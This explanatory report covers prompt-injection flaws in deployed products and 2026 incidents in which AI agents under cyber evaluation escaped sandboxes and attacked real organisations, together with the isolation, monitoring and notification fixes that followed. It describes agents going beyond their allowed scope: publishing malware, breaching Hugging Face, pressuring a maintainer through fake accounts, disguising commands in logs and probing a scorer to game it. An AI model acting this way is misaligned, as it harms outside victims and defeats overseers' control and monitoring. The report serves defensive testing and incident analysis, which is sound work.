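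Dziemian and colleagues likewise note that their contestants saw the earlier conversation and knew exactly which action to trigger, while most real attackers would have to discover both. They therefore call their rates an upper bound for single-turn attacks, not an estimate of how often real attacks succeed. Attackers who can influence an agent over several turns might do better. The researchers add that even a low rate matters when an agent reads thousands of outside documents a day, although that depends on how many are hostile.

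Less skilled attackers can copy an expert's work, so a shop that pays refunds of up to $100 could face expert attacks even though few experts would spend a week attacking it. The largest group of similar attacks in the 2026 contest came from a single participant. Its 63 slightly different variations worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models.

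## Incidents in deployed systems and during tests

The contests used simulated tools, so successful attacks harmed nobody. Incidents involve real data and computers, and investigators can often work out which control was missing. Several of the most serious incidents of 2026 began when AI agents being evaluated in security tests attacked outside organisations.

### Four failures in deployed systems

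EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711) was a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which answers questions using a worker's e-mails and files. Researchers at Aim Security showed that an outsider could extract confidential material by sending an employee an e-mail containing hidden instructions. When the employee later asked a related question, Copilot retrieved the e-mail and placed it in the model's input alongside confidential material. The model then put some of that material in an image's address, and the material leaked when the employee's browser fetched the image.

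Microsoft already filtered injected instructions and restricted outside links, but the attack got past both. Microsoft fixed the flaw and said no customers had been affected. The system had no reliable way to stop a stranger's text from causing data to leave the company. Testers could have checked for this by planting a harmless e-mail and watching their own server for the image request, as in the ticket test on the support assistant.

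Langflow, an open-source program for building agents, had a flaw in its server code rather than in a model's behavior. One of its web addresses accepted program code to check, and the check could run part of that code. Versions before 1.3.0 didn't require a login at that address, so anyone who could reach the server could take it over (CVE-2025-3248). In May 2025, CISA listed the flaw as one that attackers were already exploiting. A login requirement would have kept strangers out, and a sandbox would have limited the damage. A penetration tester could have found the missing login requirement by sending a request without logging in, and static analysis might have traced the submitted code to the function that ran it.

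In May 2025 Asana, which makes project-management software, opened an MCP server through which customers could connect language models to their projects. In June it found a bug that could show one organisation's data to users in another, even without an attack, and it took the server offline for repairs. The server needed to check that each requested record belonged to the requester's organisation. Testers could have exposed the fault before launch by putting an invented phrase in one organisation's test account and searching for it from a test account in another.

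The fourth case is a supply-chain attack by an AI agent. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a test in which the model Claude Mythos 5 had to break into a fictional company and retrieve a hidden string. The test environment should have had no internet access, but it did. The model published a malicious package on PyPI, the public repository for Python software. PyPI's security systems removed the package after about an hour, but 15 real systems had already downloaded and run it.

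One of them belonged to a security company that installs new packages to check them for malware. The package copied the company's credentials, and the model used them to get further into the company's systems. Anthropic believes the company's scanner treated PyPI packages as safe to install. The scanner needed a sandbox with no useful credentials and no open route to the internet. The company could have tested for this with a harmless package that tried to send out a dummy password.

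### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The test, ExploitGym, measures whether a model can turn a software vulnerability into a working attack. OpenAI explains in its technical report that it ran the agents without its usual safeguards to measure their full ability. The agents had no direct internet access, but they could fetch software packages from an internal repository that could reach the internet. Many of the agents had used the same credentials for that repository.

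The problem began two months earlier, during training. Agents whose tasks depended on missing files left notes for one another in the repository, and by 26 May some had used a flaw in it to reach the internet. OpenAI then had several chances to intervene:

- Late May: An internal team saw an agent using the notes, along with some forbidden internet access.
- 27 June: A monitoring tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to an ExploitGym run, but the on-call staff advised that the run did not have to stop.
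- 5 July: The repository had crashed, and responders found that someone had gained administrator control of it. OpenAI rebuilt it, blocked the known flaws and resumed its cyber evaluations on 7 July.

On 8 July, agents reached the internet again. Over the next few days, they found Hugging Face users' credentials already exposed online. They used these together with flaws in Hugging Face's software to run code on 41 of its production workers (the processes that handle uploaded datasets) and to download four private code repositories. Those workers opened files from strangers and also held production credentials, the same dangerous combination as in the malware scanner.

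Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. The next day, OpenAI wrote to Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its data was affected. A separate alert on 19 July led OpenAI to investigate its agents, and it found Hugging Face credentials among their files. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of those credentials in response to the breach.

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, gives a partly independent account in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Its three investigators, one of them from Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI. They report that about 1,200 agents sent one another more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of these agents joined the attack.

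OpenAI and METR disagree in their reports about the purpose of the attack. OpenAI writes that the agents were trying to find the solutions online. METR concludes that they were mainly trying to learn how the automatic scorer worked. The agents had already worked out how to generate the answers, but their messages show that they expected the scorer to reject an answer obtained in the wrong way. If METR is right, keeping the solutions off the internet would not have removed the main reason for the attack.

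Both reports connect the behaviour to tasks that the agents couldn't complete as intended. OpenAI found that no model had solved 198 of ExploitGym's 898 tasks. These made up 22 per cent of the test but 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed in their messages. Some of the 198 may be possible but very hard, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of impossible tasks. It is still a good reason for test designers to check whether a task has a solution before running thousands of agents on it.

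### Anthropic's four incidents

OpenAI disclosed its agents' role on 21 July. Two days later, Anthropic began searching its own cyber evaluations for similar cases and soon found three, including the malicious package. In another, the fictional target shared its name with a real company's website. When Claude Opus 4.7 had trouble reaching the simulated target, it attacked the real company in four runs and accessed a database with several hundred rows of production data. In the third, an internal research model scanned about 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application, then stopped after concluding that the company was real.

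All three incidents took place in environments built by Irregular, a company that creates security evaluations. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular had left them connected. The prompts also did not limit where the models could search. Anthropic acknowledges that checking every connection beforehand and watching the logs during the runs would have helped reveal the problem sooner. The first two victims that Anthropic contacted had not noticed the intrusions.

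The search covered 141,006 runs but missed another set of runs that also had internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports a fourth incident, from January. Anthropic found it about seven months later, in August, while collecting transcripts for METR. The company then searched about 481 million transcripts and found no other case of similar or greater severity. A letter from the Office of Rep. Casar, a member of the US Congress, criticises Anthropic because an April incident went undetected for roughly three months.

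Anthropic also changed its explanation of the incidents. In July it said they were closer to an operational failure than a model failure, because the models had written that the systems they attacked were simulated. By September, it thought the models' reasoning was biased towards continuing the task. Its researchers reran Mythos 5 from points in the transcript and added evidence that the internet was real. The model acknowledged possible harm more often but usually went ahead, and it stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. In similar replays, the internal research model mostly continued its attack, so its original decision to stop may have been luck.

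The later explanation has better support because it rests on experiments as well as what the models wrote. But it doesn't excuse the open connection, since Anthropic itself believes none of the four incidents would have happened if the environments had been isolated as intended.

### The UK AI Security Institute's 122 runs

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI, unrelated to Japan's AISI) had connected its agents to the internet on purpose. According to its *Incident Report*, the institute tests models under deliberately permissive conditions to learn what an attacker could do with them, and it had also disabled some safety filters. Out-Law reports that nobody had explicitly told the agents what they were not allowed to do online.

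Willison (2026) quotes the institute's technical report, which covers 122 runs of two cyber challenges between 25 and 28 July. Cyber Daily reports that agents took unsanctioned action against real people or organisations in ten of the runs. The institute counted 19 such actions, 17 of them by one model. In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to press its maintainer to accept it. The attempts failed, and the institute knows of no resulting harm.

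AISI's staff noticed the activity on 28 July, when it had been going on for up to three days, and began investigating within an hour. They ended the tests, quarantined the environments and briefed the National Cyber Security Centre.

The institute later used simulated copies of the test to examine why the model behaved this way. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model often attacked even in situations where it said, when asked directly, that this would harm real people. The study found similar results in other companies' models, though the problem was most prominent in Mythos 5.

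Meta, Google and the Chinese company Moonshot AI are among the other developers that have disclosed unwanted behaviour by agents, according to The Indian Express' *UK’s AI safety institute finds Mythos 5 kept targeting real people*. Kumari writes in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* that the case of Meta's model Muse Spark exposed weaknesses in testing environments and access controls. Irregular has promised a white paper on the recent incidents, according to Piracy Monitor's *AI agents caught engaging in impersonation, social engineering, embedding malicious code*. In its statement, Irregular argues that such discoveries demonstrate the need for rigorous testing. They also show that the tests need stronger controls, which Irregular accepts.

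The three best-documented sets of incidents had different network arrangements.

| Tests run by | Intended internet access | Actual access | How the operator found out |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | None directly | Indirect, through flaws in a shared service | An internal alert, three days after Hugging Face announced the breach |
| Anthropic | None | Open by mistake | Searches of old transcripts, prompted by OpenAI's disclosure |
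| AISI | Open | Open | Staff noticed unusual activity |

### Isolation and named targets

A scope document for human testers can leave some decisions to their judgement, because a person who notices that a target belongs to a third party will usually stop and ask. These incidents show that an AI agent may not stop, so the test environment has to enforce the scope.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) sets out rules for partners that test its unreleased models with reduced safeguards. By default, the sandbox should have no internet access and should connect only to the service that runs the model. Partners should verify this before every evaluation. They should also have the model try to escape under close human supervision, ideally inside a second sandbox, and tell it to stop and report if it succeeds.

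OpenAI had already blocked direct internet access, so its changes focus on indirect routes. It now bars high-risk tests from reaching the internet through other services, requires virtual machines for untrusted model code, and adds two separate layers of network isolation. These changes address the failure, in which the package repository, a supporting service, became an indirect route to the internet. OpenAI says some of these protections are still in progress, and its report doesn't include an outside test of the new design.

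Isolating tests from the internet makes it harder for AISI to achieve its aim of giving agents what a real attacker would have. AISI reports in *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) that it paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened internet access before resuming most of its work around the start of October. A test without any internet access may underestimate a capable attacker. Copying the relevant websites into the sandbox could preserve some realism without putting the sites' owners at risk.

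Anthropic also requires each prompt to name the permitted targets and actions. It wants limits written as instructions, such as "You should not access the internet", which still apply if the sandbox fails and the model finds an open connection. A statement that there is no access would then be false, and would give the model a reason to treat real websites as part of the exercise. Test designers can avoid confusion over names by using web addresses reserved for examples, which no company can register.

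Clear instructions affect some models more than others. Opus 4.7 went ahead much less often when Anthropic added clues that the attack was unauthorised to the transcript. According to the Indian Express, Mythos 5's attack rate didn't fall when AISI's researchers told it that the target was a real person with no connection to the test. Naming the permitted targets is therefore useful, but a firewall still has to block everything else. AISI (2026) also concludes that environments must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.

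Suppose the retailer's testers use an agent to attack the copy of the support assistant. They could let the agent connect only to the copy's chat page, contact form and tools. Before the test, they could check that the agent cannot reach a server they own that is not on that list. They should also check the connections of every service the agent uses. For example, if the copy's e-mail tool still works, the agent could contact real people without opening a website.

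### Live monitoring and the authority to stop

Before July, Anthropic monitored some high-risk evaluations as they ran but generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts afterwards. It has since built a classifier, a model that sorts activity into categories, to detect attempts to escape or unexpected internet access. When the classifier flags an action, the software blocks it, ends the task and alerts a person. AISI has also added monitoring during its tests.

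A monitor's effectiveness depends partly on what it reads. Anthropic tested its new monitors on the incidents and found that the live blocking ones caught the behaviour reliably. Another set, which reviews a model's written reasoning afterwards, would have missed the Mythos 5 incident because it too accepted the model's argument that the environment was simulated. Anthropic designed these monitors after it knew about the incidents, so the test is weak evidence of how they would handle an unfamiliar attack.

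An agent may also tamper with the record of its actions. METR found that agents had successfully disguised some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. OpenAI writes that none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors ultimately see. These statements are hard to reconcile unless they refer to different records. Either way, testers should compare the transcript with network logs that the agent cannot reach, because any connection opened by a disguised command should still appear there.

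On 27 June, OpenAI's staff received the alert, knew which evaluation had caused it and decided to let the evaluation continue. Under the new procedure, the most serious alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment. If they can't establish within 30 minutes that an alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. It is also working on software to stop an evaluation if nobody responds to an alert.

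This makes stopping the default when staff are uncertain, which is a substantial improvement over the decision in June. It will also interrupt some harmless tests, and staff who see many false alarms may start to dismiss alarms too quickly. Anthropic had this problem in training, where human reviewers sometimes dismissed correct warnings about flawed environments. The retailer's scope already lets either company halt the test by telephone, but an agent that works overnight also needs an automatic stop.

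OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. But an earlier alert would have prevented the breach only if OpenAI's staff had acted on it, and they had responded to the June alert without stopping the evaluation.

### Notice to outsiders

Testers can agree in advance who will contact an affected organisation and how quickly, even though they can't list every possible victim. Anthropic identified its first three incidents on Friday 24 July and notified the affected organisations on Monday 27 July, though at first it couldn't reach one of them. It also gave PyPI's team information to help identify the package. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face on the day it found the matching credentials.

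Three days is a long time for stolen credentials to remain usable, so a scope document could require testers to send the first notice within a few hours, even if they don't yet know the full damage. It could also name a national security agency to contact when the victim is unknown or doesn't answer. The logs have to record outside addresses and times, because otherwise the testers may know that an agent left the sandbox but not whom to warn.

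These rules have to cover more than cybersecurity tests. Engadget's *Anthropic says its AI agents tried to break into government websites* describes later findings from ordinary evaluations. In one, a model performing example tasks on web pages submitted a false tip about an unsolved homicide to the Philadelphia police, who flagged it as spam. In another, a model trying to identify where a photograph was taken used access tokens it had found to request data from a government map server. Anthropic has stopped running some of these evaluations and moved others offline or rebuilt them so that their tasks don't reach live websites. It has also restricted the tools that give models internet access.

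### What incidents can prove

One confirmed incident proves that a failure is possible. The Hugging Face breach, for example, showed that agents can escape a sandbox that has no direct internet access. Detailed incident timelines also show which warnings people had and how they responded, which laboratory experiments rarely reveal.

Incidents don't show how often such failures happen. In its first search, Anthropic found attacks in 6 of 141,006 runs (about 0.004 per cent), while AISI found unsanctioned actions in 10 of 122 runs (about 8 per cent). These rates are a poor guide to which organisation was more careful, because all of AISI's agents had internet access, while Anthropic's total includes many runs that only might have had it. The models, tasks and definitions also differed. Neither rate can be used to predict how often a customer-service assistant would attack anyone, since the agents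 in both cases had instructions to hack something and lacked some of their usual safeguards.

Replays can measure how often a model does something in one specific situation. Kumari reports that, from a chosen point in the AISI transcript, Mythos 5 began the attack on the software project in 83 per cent of Anthropic's replays, compared with between 0 and 13 per cent for three other models. This is good evidence that the models differ at that point, but it doesn't show how often a model would reach it. OpenAI reports that its standard product instructions and software can reduce attacks on outside infrastructure by a factor of more than 100 in ExploitGym, though it calls these experiments preliminary.

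Disclosure is also selective. Anthropic looked for incidents because OpenAI had announced one, and OpenAI linked its agents to a breach that Hugging Face had already made public. An organisation that never searches its transcripts has nothing to report and may look safer than one that does. EchoLeak became public because the researchers who found it chose to publish, but a criminal would probably have kept a similar flaw secret.

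Even outside investigators depend on the company's cooperation. OpenAI set the period that METR could examine, which excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own response, and it could redact non-public information. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models worth about $400,000. It states that OpenAI removed nothing important beyond what the report notes. The investigators acknowledge considering whether their report might discourage other companies from inviting such reviews. They stand by their conclusions, but OpenAI's account is the only source for the missing warnings in May and June.

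METR wants future investigations to also establish which safeguards were active, whether training reinforced the behaviour, and whether the planned remedies address its causes, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. Anthropic has signed an agreement giving METR access, initially for eight weeks, to its staff and to transcripts from outside the period of the incidents.

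METR, which also runs evaluations, wrote in August that an initial scan had found no evidence of its agents hacking third parties, and it promised a more detailed update (METR, 2026). Anthropic's first scan missed an incident, so METR's detailed review will be much better evidence than its initial scan.
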